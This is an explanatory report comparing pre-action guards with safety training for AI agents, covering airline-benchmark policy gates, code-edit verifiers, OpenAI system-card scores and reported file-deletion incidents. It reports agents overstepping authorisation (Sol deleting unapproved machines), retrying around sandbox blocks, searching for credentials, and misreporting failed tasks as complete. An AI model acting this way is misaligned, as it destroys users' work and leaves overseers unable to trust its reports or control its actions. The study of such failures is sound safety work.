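Some emails are worth resending even though the first may have gone. Let B be the benefit of getting the message through, D the harm of a duplicate and x the probability that the first one has gone or will go. Resending is better than stopping only if x < B/(B + D). If a second lunch invitation does half as much harm as the first does good, the limit is two thirds, so the assistant can resend when x is 50 per cent. If a duplicate payment instruction does 20 times as much harm as the first does good, the limit is under 5 per cent. In Li's test with varying delays, 82 per cent of the delays were no longer than an hour.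 With q = 0.5, an empty folder after an hour leaves x at 15 per cent, which is above that limit, so the assistant should not resend the payment instruction.

Telling a model that a guard will check its repeated requests can make the model less cautious. Li tested a guard that told the model it would verify any repeat first. When requests arrived late, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3 per cent of episodes, down from 12, and its duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 per cent. Like the model's own check, the guard's check could not detect requests still in transit. A guard should tell the model that the outcome is unknown, without implying that the guard can determine it.

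The user also needs to know that the outcome is uncertain. In 90 per cent of the episodes with duplicates, Li's agents reported the task as completed, and in 80 per cent they also listed nothing as uncertain. For the reply to the client, a truthful message would be: "The mail service timed out at 10:04. I can't confirm whether your reply went out, and it was not in Sent Items at 10:10. I have not sent it again, and I have kept the draft. Please check with the client before you resend it."

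## Two experiments with checks that run before the action

A guard that runs before an action can prevent damage, while one that runs after a timeout can only try to determine what has already happened. Two experiments published in 2026 measured how well guards that run before the action work. In the first, the guard checked whether an airline's policy allowed the action. In the second, which used shell commands and code edits, it checked whether the action was valid and would be applied in the right place.

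### Valid calls that leave the wrong record

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested guards, which they call gates, on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. A simulated customer makes a request to the agent, which has a written policy and tools to read and change a reservation database. Some tasks require the agent to refuse a request that breaks the policy, while others require it to make a change correctly (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). To pass, the agent must leave the database in the right state, and the conversation must meet some written criteria.

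The airline tools do not enforce the policy. The cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists and then marks it as cancelled, even if the policy forbids the cancellation. Suppose a customer with a cheap ticket asks to cancel a week-old booking but claims to have made it this morning, which would put the request inside the 24-hour cancellation period. If the agent believes the customer, it sends a well-formed request, the tool cancels the reservation, and the agent reports success.

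Reddy and colleagues call this a silent wrong-state failure, in which the final database is wrong but no tool has reported an error. It made up 78 per cent of the failures they saw with GPT-4o mini, a cheap model. Rerunning the agent doesn't help much, because nothing in the transcript shows which runs need repeating.

The category includes broken rules, but also runs where the agent forgets to make a change. Those runs also end with a wrong database and no error, and a guard that can only refuse actions can't fix that.

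### What each gate reads

Each gate is a short piece of code that receives the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current database, and returns either "allow" or "reject". It does not change anything or consult a model. If a gate rejects a call, the tool does not run, and the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

| Gate | What it refuses | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
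| Cancellation | Cancellations outside the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken | 161 | 100% |
| Read before write | Changes to a record the agent has not read in this session | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage | Changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against the policy | 42 | 5% |
| Passenger count | Any change to the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

Reddy and colleagues compared the blocked calls from several runs with the benchmark's reference solutions and counted a block as correct if the reference solution didn't include that change. A block counted as correct may not have stopped a violation, since the policy may allow changes that the reference solution doesn't need.

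The gates fail open, meaning that if a gate's code raises an exception, the software logs the error and lets the call through. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that bugs in the gates would not block legitimate calls. In a live system, a cancellation gate that lost its database connection would let every cancellation through until somebody repaired it.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a fail-closed guard and tests it on the same benchmark. The guard refuses a call when the evidence for a rule is missing, so a lost departure record doesn't count as proof that a flight "has not departed". It also records each call before running it, so the agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown.

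### Results with and without the gates

GPT-4o mini attempted each of the 50 airline tasks five times. The gates raised its success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks it completed on all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 per cent.

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks on which a gate blocked something, where the success rate rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 per cent, though that increase may be due to chance. With the gates, 145 of 250 runs still failed, compared with 176 without them.

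Two other groups put similar guards in front of the same airline tools. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents software that turns a policy document into guards and removes rules that could not work. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026), the agent's own model wrote 16 rules from the policy. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded.

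| Study | Agent | No guard | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | 73.0% | 75.5% |

The simulated customers differed between studies, so only comparisons within a row are fair. The GPT-5.2 result comes from a single set of five attempts per task, and the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to 21 points. The Gemma gain on single attempts may also be due to chance, although the gain in completing a task on two, three or four attempts was significant. Qwen3.6-35B gained little because it rarely broke a rule that the guard could check (7 of 200 runs without the guard).

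A guard can also lower the success rate. LeanGuard reduced it from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent across five Qwen models and three kinds of customer service. With LeanGuard, the agents carried out no calls that its policy forbids, compared with at least 33 without it.

Gates also help little when the tools already enforce the rules, as many of the benchmark's retail tools do. On eight retail tasks, Reddy and colleagues counted 40 successes in 64 runs without gates and 37 with them. A bug in one gate caused much of the difference by blocking corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

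### Is a gate with 40 false refusals worth keeping?

Reddy and colleagues credit nearly all of the 12-point gain on the airline tasks to the cancellation gate, which made no false refusals. Their test of removing gates one at a time from a set of five fits poorly with this. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by only 2 points, and removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. They give no margins of error for these changes, so some may be noise.

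The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, and 40 of them were legitimate. On a benchmark that counts every failed task equally, a developer should remove or rewrite it. Under the decision rule from the first section, the gate is worth having only if a wrong change does more than 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, because it blocked 20 right changes for every wrong one. A wrong deletion exceeds that threshold at the earlier value of L = 500, though a mispriced suitcase does not.

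Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks throughout. Other tasks might reveal more false refusals.

### Gates compared with more reasoning

*Reason Less, Verify More* does not compare reasoning levels, despite its title, because GPT-5.2 ran only at its default level. Reddy and colleagues also did not test a prompt that stresses the rules or a step in which the agent reviews its own plan.

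They argue that a stronger prompt could not help when a customer lies, because the agent knows the rule but has the facts wrong. In one such task, earlier models succeeded in 16 of 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them. But the agent can read the same database as the gates, so it could have discovered the lie by looking up the booking time. More careful reasoning might therefore have helped.

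Zhang and colleagues did vary reasoning. Their agent managed a ten-step purchasing plan while the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and mentioned others that the agent had already finished. The agent had to carry out each valid step exactly once, unless the user told it to repeat one. A run with any mistake counted as a failure. The table shows how often Qwen3-235B succeeded in 128 runs per setting.

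| What the agent had | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 38% | 80% |
| The conversation and an accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction and a guard that refuses invalid steps | 98% | 95% |

On the ten-step plan, reasoning closed most of the gap between the agent with only the conversation and the guarded agent. It helped less on a harder 15-step plan, where it raised the conversation-only agent's success rate from 50 to 63 per cent, while the guarded agent reached 93 per cent with reasoning. The benefit also depended on the agent being told to perform each step once. When the user's brief omitted that instruction, reasoning changed the result on the ten-step plan only from 27 to 29 per cent.

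Other experiments also gave mixed results. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), reasoning reduced the violation rate for every size of Qwen3 model tested, but not by making the models check more often. The 8-billion-parameter model looked up the state about three times per episode without reasoning and about one and a half times with it. *SafePyramid* (2026) reports that extra reasoning helped GPT-5.5 apply policies with interlocking rules but did little for simple ones.

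Reasoning may help least when an agent has to recognise that no action is needed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), agents received reports of bugs that did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5 per cent of runs at the lowest reasoning effort and 65.8 per cent at the highest, a difference that was not significant. Changing the prompt helped more than increasing the reasoning effort.

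For destructive actions, the kind of error matters as much as the success rate. In the purchasing test, most of the errors that remained with the guard were steps the agent failed to carry out, because a guard can block an action but can't make the agent perform one. A missing step usually does less damage than a wrong deletion.

### Measuring a guard against a known answer

The first experiment's benchmark scores reflect both the guard's decisions and the agent's ability to recover from them. The second experiment, from September 2026, tested the guard alone, using purpose-built commands and edits whose correct effects were known before anything ran.

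In this set-up, an agent proposes an action *a* in a state *s*, and the correct result *t* is fixed in advance. A verifier V(a, s) either admits the action or refuses it. If it admits the action, execution produces a result E(a, s). There are three possible outcomes:

- **Success:** the verifier admits the action, and E(a, s) = t.
- **Clean failure:** the verifier refuses, or the tool reports an error, and nothing changes.
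- **Silent failure:** the verifier admits the action, E(a, s) ≠ t, and no error appears.

For shell commands, the verifier checked the syntax, whether the program existed on the computer, and whether the program's help text listed the options in the command. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, it caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands and wrongly refused 10 per cent of the valid ones. The first two checks caught half of the errors, and the third caused all the false refusals because the verifier's list of options was incomplete. A more selective version caught the same share of errors and wrongly refused 7 per cent of valid commands.

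For code, the researchers made 640 edits to 224 files and then disturbed the files. When the text had moved by one line, 99.1 per cent of the edits that named a line number corrupted the file without an error. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one in 12.7 per cent of cases. Edits that quoted the text they were replacing usually failed cleanly, because the program could not find it. Jiang and colleagues found a similar contrast between agents that click at coordinates and agents that name the page element.

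The researchers then built a guard for edits. It requires a minimum amount of quoted text and accepts an exact match if there is only one, ignoring differences in spacing if necessary. Otherwise, it accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90 per cent similar and much closer than the next-best candidate. In 8,320 trials, the guard allowed one silent error. It completed 51 per cent of edits to a single passage in a disturbed file. The most permissive matching method completed 98 per cent but silently misplaced 2.3 per cent.

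These checks establish that an action is well formed and has a clear target, but not that it is a good idea. A command that deletes the wrong folder has correct syntax, an existing program and valid options, so the verifier accepts it. The request that deleted the PocketOS volume was also valid.

The errors were artificial too. The researchers checked only 42 commands and 9 edits written by a real model, and all were valid, so the experiment can't show how many real mistakes the guards would catch.

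### The trade-off between applicability and safety

Two measures describe such a guard. Applicability is the share of all proposed actions that the guard admits and that turn out correct. Safety is one minus the silent-error rate among admitted actions. With N proposed actions, S successes and W silent failures,

applicability = S / N and safety = 1 − W / (S + W).

The following counts are invented. An agent proposes 1,000 deletions, of which 960 are correct and 40 would silently remove the wrong item. The last two columns give the total value when a correct deletion adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts either 500 or 5.

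| Guard | Correct, admitted | Wrong, admitted | Applicability | Safety | Value if L = 500 | Value if L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 960 | 40 | 96% | 96.0% | −19,040 | 760 |
| Loose | 940 | 10 | 94% | 98.9% | −4,060 | 890 |
| Strict | 600 | 1 | 60% | 99.8% | 100 | 595 |

If the harm from a wrong deletion is set at 500, only the strict guard is better than refusing everything, even though it blocks 360 correct deletions. If a soft delete reduces the harm to 5, the loose guard is best. The strict guard becomes better than the loose one when the harm from a wrong deletion is more than about 38 times the benefit of a correct one. For the single-passage code edits, the corresponding threshold is about 20 times, and below it the permissive method is better despite its misplaced edits.

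Neither measure is enough alone. A guard that allows only one action and gets it right has perfect safety, and safety is undefined for a guard that refuses everything. With the airline gates built by Yu and colleagues, the share of agents' completed changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent, but the number of changes also fell, from 353 to 116. The share of runs that succeeded without breaking any of the rules checked rose from 32.4 to 47.6 per cent, so the agents were not simply doing less.

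The code guard's error rate of 1 in 8,320 also depends on the denominator, which counts every trial, including those in which the guard refused the edit. If it admitted half of them, the rate among admitted edits would be about 1 in 4,200.

### When an agent can recover from a false refusal

The argument for the strict guard is that an agent can recover from a false refusal but not from silent corruption. According to the paper on the second experiment, a false alarm wastes one step.

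This is plausible for code. When the guard refuses an ambiguous edit, the file stays unchanged and the agent learns which two passages matched, so it can reread the file and quote more text. However, the researchers tested individual edits and did not measure how often an agent recovers. They name a test within full agent sessions as the next step.

The airline tasks provide some less encouraging evidence. In one of them, a gate correctly blocked GPT-4o mini's request, but the agent kept getting refused and failed all five attempts. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested guards written in ordinary program code on three stronger models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of tasks completed on all four attempts fell from 72 to 58 per cent overall, and from 50 to 19 per cent on tasks that required a change to the database. Kang and colleagues attribute the loss to the guards blocking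 legitimate changes.

Some false refusals leave the agent with no way forward. When Yu and colleagues used a model to extract rules from a policy, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication. In another case, an instruction to confirm that a bill was overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. In successful runs of the unguarded agent, this rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

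A guard can also refuse a step without the user finding out. In the purchasing test by Zhang and colleagues, the guard notified the agent of a refusal only on the next turn. As a result, with Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 refused steps appeared to the user as completed. When the guard notified the agent in the same turn, none of the 89 refused steps did.

Explaining a refusal also helps. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that included the broken rule and a hint. With the explanation, agents recovered 48 actions instead of 34, and task success rose for four of the five models. The gates in Reddy and colleagues' experiment also returned reasons, so the explanations may account for some of the gain in that experiment.

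So the claim holds when the agent learns of the refusal at once, the guard will accept a corrected request, and the delay does no harm. Not every system meets these conditions. The other half of the claim also needs qualifying, because developers can restore a corrupted file from version control and an airline can reinstate a reservation, if somebody notices the damage.

### What the guards could not check

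The checks in both experiments work best on questions that code can settle exactly. A program can determine whether a flight has departed, whether the number of passengers would change, or whether a quoted passage appears once in a file. It is much harder to determine in code whether the customer agreed to the booking. Kang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the airline policy's requirements concern procedure, such as obtaining consent or reading a record first. Code that receives only the arguments of a call can't check these requirements.

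Kang and colleagues' solution is a second model that reads the whole conversation before each change. It raised the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed on all four attempts from 72 to 78 per cent, and GPT-5.4's share from 46 to 58 per cent. When they hid the conversation from one version of the second model, the agent failed all 104 runs that required a change. The second model can also make mistakes, and it takes time. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt this approach, their simulations took 74 per cent longer on average.

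LeanGuard, by Sankar and colleagues, checks consent in code. It accepts a confirmation only if it comes from a trusted record, applies to one exact proposal, and has not been used before. The approved message list proposed for Yue's inbox works the same way.

Any such guard depends on the state it reads. Sankar and colleagues proved mathematically that LeanGuard allows only what its policy permits, but its protection depends on two conditions. The guard's information must match the real system, and every consequential call must pass through the guard. Zhang and colleagues tested the first condition by corrupting their own guard's record of which steps were finished and which depended on others. With about one error per run, the success rate fell from 98 to 72 per cent, and with six or seven it fell to 6 per cent. A single step wrongly marked as done was enough to make a run fail.

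Neither of the two main experiments tests a state that changes between the check and the action. In the airline tasks, only the agent's tools change the reservations, so nothing else can alter a booking between a gate's approval and the call. The read-before-write gate would not catch such a change either, because it checks whether the agent has read the record in the current session, not how long ago. In the code experiment, the text moves after the agent has chosen its target but before the guard checks it. The guard handles this stale read well, but the file does not change again between the check and the edit.

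The code guard's one silent error occurred in that last step. The guard passed an approved edit to a standard program called "patch", which tolerates small differences in the surrounding text, and "patch" applied it in a different place. The file had not changed, but the guard and "patch" had used different rules to find the target. The researchers could remove this error by making "patch" stricter.

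## Training coding models to avoid destructive actions

A guard can only check for dangers that someone specified in advance. The alternative is to train the model to be careful, so that it stops when it finds an unexpected file or a missing name. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published scores for this kind of caution since November 2025 in its system cards, the safety reports released with new models.

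### A test in which someone else edits the files

The test first appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which covers a model built for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI was worried that harmless-sounding instructions can lead to dangerous commands. An agent told to "clean the folder" may run `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, and an agent told to "reset the branch" may run `git reset --hard`, which discards edits not yet committed to the project's history.

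OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered the user's edits during a task. For example, an agent might be repairing a payment module while the user changes a line in the same file. If the agent mistakes that change for an error and restores the old version, the user loses their work.

OpenAI recreated this situation during reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens rewarded behavior. A simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent earned a reward if it did not revert them. The test measures whether a model preserves such edits and avoids destructive actions. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used the same training and added a prompt to make the agent clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

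Another party therefore changes the files during the task, unlike in the gate experiments of the previous section. But the training can't prevent stale reads, because it only teaches a model to respect changes the model has seen.

### The scores, model by model

The middle group of scores below comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the last group from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, of which Sol is the most capable and Luna the cheapest.

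| Card | Model | Avoided destruction | Failures per 1,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | 66% | 340 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex | 70% | 300 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 75% | 250 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 76% | 240 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 88% | 120 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 140 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 90% | 100 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 88% | 120 |
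| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 170 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 190 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 270 |

GPT-5.5 appears twice because OpenAI measured it again for the July card, and it warns that such values can shift a little between cards.

The early gains were large. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomed the rise to 88 per cent but noted that the model still failed in the other 12 per cent of cases. The trend then reversed with Sol. OpenAI describes its score as slightly below GPT-5.5's, but the failure rate rose from 12 to 17 per cent, an increase of about two fifths.

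Some of that increase may come from a change in the prompts. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra cautionary prompts, and it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. If GPT-5.5 still had those prompts in the July test, the gap doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was trained better.

A model can avoid all destruction by doing nothing, so the July card includes a stricter measure that also requires the model to complete the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 44 per cent on it. Out of 1,000 test cases, Sol would therefore overwrite something in 170, preserve the data but get the task wrong in 390, and preserve the data and complete the task correctly in 440.

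### When the agent has to undo its own work

In the April card, OpenAI reported a second test, in which an agent must revert its own changes after a long session and leave the user's work in place. This is harder because the agent must remember which changes it made.

GPT-5.3-Codex avoided destructive actions in 88 per cent of cases on the first test, but on this one it preserved the user's work in only 8 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for its predecessor. Whatever it had learned about leaving other people's edits alone did not transfer to a task that required removing edits.

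OpenAI then trained its agents on this kind of task. In deliberately difficult cases, GPT-5.5 reverted the changes perfectly 52 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent for GPT-5.4. It preserved the user's work in 57 per cent of cases, only slightly more than GPT-5.4's 53 per cent, and damaged it in the rest.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol did without permission

The overwrite test uses situations that OpenAI designed. To estimate what a new model would do in ordinary work, OpenAI removes the last turn from past coding sessions by its own staff and has the new model produce that turn. Another model simulates the tools' replies. A monitoring model then grades any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking for approval.

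In the July card, OpenAI reports that Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 and that monitoring of real use inside the company showed a similar increase, though the absolute rate remained low. The increase does not measure deletions alone, because the category also includes leaking data and disabling monitoring systems.

In one of the examples, a user had authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost.

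After the "not found" result, Sol should have been unsure which machines the user meant. Instead, it guessed and applied the user's approval to different machines. A fixed list of approved items, as proposed for Yue's inbox, would have blocked this because machines 5, 6 and 7 would not have been on it.

OpenAI attributes such behavior to eagerness to finish the task and to a loose reading of instructions, in which the model assumes an action is allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited it. This assumption is fail-open because the model proceeds when permission is unclear. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings contributed, and has seen stronger effects with system prompts that stress persistence. A customer who writes "keep going until it's done" in a system prompt may therefore undo some of the caution the model learned in training.

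### The results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports better results from a different test. The models worked in realistic office applications with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, and each task had a safe way to finish. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9 per cent of cases and Astra in 0.0 per cent. These figures can't be added to the table above because the tasks are different.

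OpenAI also ran the test with the confirmation policy that users get by default, a written instruction that tells the model when to stop and get approval. Astra and all three GPT-5.6 models then scored 0.0 per cent for destructive actions. Written advice was less effective in the experiment by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian. The difference may be that OpenAI trains its models to follow this kind of policy.

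Even a perfect score on 500 cases would be consistent with a failure rate of 0.6 per cent, three times what the 0.998 threshold allows.

OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on 54,218 tasks in simulated coding sessions. The monitor flagged Astra at severity 3 or above 34 times and Sol 73 times, or about 630 and 1,350 times per million tasks. These flags again covered all kinds of misbehavior. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of sessions, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded sessions where either model expressed this awareness, the monitor still flagged Astra less often, though a model can suspect a test without saying so.

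Astra was also less likely than Sol to try to work around obstacles. In Codex, a second model can block commands that would run outside the agent's protected area. Sol tried to get around these blocks in 5 per cent of runs at the highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an "access denied" error, Sol looked for another way in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so the results are some evidence that its caution carries over to new situations. But the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, which is how the PocketOS agent got its token.

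### Files lost in use

Developers began to report missing files shortly after the release of GPT-5.6, and *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects several of these reports. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, said Sol had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, reported losing a production database after Sol ran "destructive integration tests" that he had not requested. The OECD's incident database entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), also refers to multiple developers, but its summary is AI-generated and adds little independent evidence.

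OpenAI confirmed part of this. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the company acknowledged "a handful" of deletions by models running in full-access mode without a sandbox, the protected area that limits what an agent's commands can touch. The deletions happened when the model tried to change `$HOME`, a variable that normally holds the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder and mistakenly deleted the real home folder. The following sketch shows one way this could happen.

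```
HOME=/tmp/scratch      # runs in one shell session
rm -rf "$HOME"         # runs in another, where HOME is unchanged
```

The agent believes that `$HOME` names a scratch folder. In the second session it still names the folder with the user's documents.

The evidence about Claude Code is much weaker. On 25 September 2026, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported a developer's claim, from a since-deleted Reddit post, that the agent had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar used "allegedly" in its headline but treated the deletion as fact in the text. The developer is the only source for the number of files, the time and the agent's role. Claude Code can run several of Anthropic's models, so the product's name doesn't identify the model involved.

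If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 468 files a second, which suggests it ran a single command or script rather than making thousands of separate decisions. Nobody could have read what was happening in time to stop it.

OpenAI's scores for destructive actions cover only its own models, so the report doesn't show whether Claude is more or less careful than they are. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* rates Sol "a lot worse" than Anthropic's Opus and Fable in this area, but gives no score. A fair comparison would test both companies' models on the same tasks, with the same prompts and permissions.

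### What 95 per cent means at scale

A model that avoids destruction in 95 per cent of risky situations fails in 50 out of every 1,000. To turn this into an expected number of accidents, let N be the number of tasks, r the share of them that are risky and s the model's avoidance score. The expected number is

N × r × (1 − s).

Suppose developers give an agent a million tasks a day and 1 in 1,000 is risky. If the agent avoids destructive actions in 95 per cent of the risky tasks, it destroys something 50 times a day. At Sol's test score of 83 per cent, it does so 170 times. The real number is probably lower, because OpenAI plants conflicts in its test to make it hard. Nobody has published the actual share of tasks that are risky.

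A coding model that avoids destructive actions in 95 per cent of risky situations can still be almost certain to cause an individual user a loss. If failures are independent, a developer who meets 100 such situations a year has a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 100) of a year without an accident. With a score of 99.8 per cent, the chance is 82 per cent.

The calculation also counts every failure equally, whether the agent reverts one line or empties a home folder. A model could improve its score by avoiding many small losses and still make the same rare, catastrophic mistake.

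### Where each approach is stronger

The best argument for training is that it can help prevent deletions that fall within an agent's permissions and instructions but that the user would not want. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a project folder that contains old build files and a chapter the user wrote this morning. Codex's default sandbox would not protect the chapter, because OpenAI designed it to restrict edits to the current workspace, which is where the chapter is. A rule against deleting uncommitted files would protect the chapter, but in many projects it would also protect the build files and make the clean-up useless. A careful model can recognise that the chapter looks like someone's work and check with the user before deleting it.

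The home-folder deletions are the best argument for a guard. The precondition is easy to state, and ordinary code can test it:

```
try:
    target = resolve(path)
on error:
    return refuse("location unknown")

if target is inside scratch_folder:
    delete(target)
else:
    refuse("outside the scratch folder")
```

The guard works out the real location and passes it to the deletion, so a misunderstanding about `$HOME` cannot change the target. It applies the same check when the model has run into repeated obstacles, when a prompt tells the model to persist, and after an upgrade. Customers who moved from GPT-5.5 to Sol got a model with a lower avoidance score even if they changed nothing else.

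Vaughan argues more broadly for guards, claiming that none of the reported Sol deletions happened behind Codex's sandbox or approval settings. The sandbox should have prevented the loss of a home folder, which normally lies outside the workspace. But one can't calculate how much safer the sandbox made users without knowing how many people use each mode. The reports also show why the model's own caution matters, since some users will turn the guard off and have no other protection.

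According to 0dev's *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an unverified summary, OpenAI responded to the file deletions by telling Codex not to reuse system variables, strengthening automated checks on risky deletion commands and adding more safety training.

Combining them helps only if the guard catches cases that the model gets wrong. The table shows the failures left in 1,000 risky situations.

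| Model avoids | No guard | Guard stops 60% of the model's failures | Guard stops 90% of the model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 170 | 68 | 17 |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 1 |

A 95 per cent model with the better guard leaves half as many failures as a 99 per cent model alone. But a guard that stops 90 per cent of all hazards may stop a much smaller share of those the model misses. If developers base the guard and the training on the same familiar accidents, both will tend to fail on the same unfamiliar ones. A developer has to test the guard on the model's actual mistakes to know which column applies.

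None of the scores OpenAI has published is good enough for a developer to rely on training to protect a home folder or a production volume, where the rule is clear and the loss would be enormous. Training is the better choice for the chapter among the build files, combined with a soft delete so that the file can be recovered when the model is wrong.

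## When refusing to act causes the harm

Wrongly blocking a deletion usually leaves an untidy folder or an unfinished task, but a refusal does far more damage when other people's systems depend on the blocked action. On 12 June 2025, a fault in one of Google's checks led Google Cloud, its hosting business, to reject requests worldwide for about three hours. The check was ordinary software and no AI agent was involved, but it did the same job as a guard because requests had to pass it before anything else could happen.

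### How one policy with blank fields stopped Google Cloud

Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) and Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), traces the outage to a program called Service Control. It is part of the system that checks whether each request to a Google service is authorised and within the customer's usage quota.

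On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time, but no policy used the new check yet, so nobody discovered that blank fields would crash Service Control. At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update added a policy with blank fields to the database that Service Control reads. Copies reached every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed in each one, restarted, and crashed again.

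Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had used the new check's built-in off switch to disable it everywhere. Most regions recovered within two hours. In Iowa, one of the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database, and recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

The main outage lasted from 10:49 am to 1:49 pm, and the last product recovered at 6:18 pm. Gmail, Google Drive and Google's cloud storage were among the dozens of products affected. Ventrata, which uses Google Cloud, warned that some orders and payments made through its web checkout might fail. Google's status page also went down, so Google didn't post its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began.

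According to Google's report, the system failed closed because error handling was missing, not because Google had decided to refuse requests whenever a quota check failed. Google promised to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can "still serve API requests" when one check fails. It also promised to roll out changes to global data gradually and to disable new code in critical programs by default.

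Failing open makes sense for a quota check. If the check is down for three hours, some customers exceed their limits, and Google can deal with that afterwards. Failing open would be a poor choice for authorisation, because one customer might read another's data. Google did not list which checks would fail open.

### The part of the lesson that applies to deletions

A guard on deletions should isolate failures but should not fail open, because nobody can undo a permanent deletion after the guard recovers. If the guard can't read one message's status, for example because a field is blank, it should refuse to delete that message without crashing, and still allow the deletion of messages whose status it can confirm.

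Anthropic's Claude Code works roughly this way in "auto mode", in which a second model, called a classifier, judges risky actions before they run. If the classifier is overloaded or gives an answer that the program can't interpret, Claude Code blocks the action, according to *錯誤參考*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide to error messages. Reads, searches and edits inside the working folder continue because they never go through the classifier.

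An overload like the one in Iowa could also hit a guard that serves thousands of agents. When the guard comes back after an outage, the agents may all retry their refused deletions in the same second. Agents can use Google's remedy, in which each program waits a random and growing time between attempts.

Google took a different approach after an outage on 27 February 2026 in the interface that customers' programs use to access its Gemini models. According to Google Cloud (2026), a configuration change disrupted a safety-filtering service that supports all the Gemini models, and customers saw increased errors for 1 hour 58 minutes. Google promised stricter checks on new releases and better monitoring, but did not propose letting requests skip the filter.

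Failing open can also cause harm, even in systems that have to keep running. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) includes Google's account of a control device that became disconnected from a network on 18 July 2025. The network failed open as designed, and at first customers noticed nothing. But eleven minutes after engineers had found the cause, the network's layout changed. Without its control device, the network sent traffic along poor routes, which caused congestion and data loss.

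### Machines that cannot simply stop

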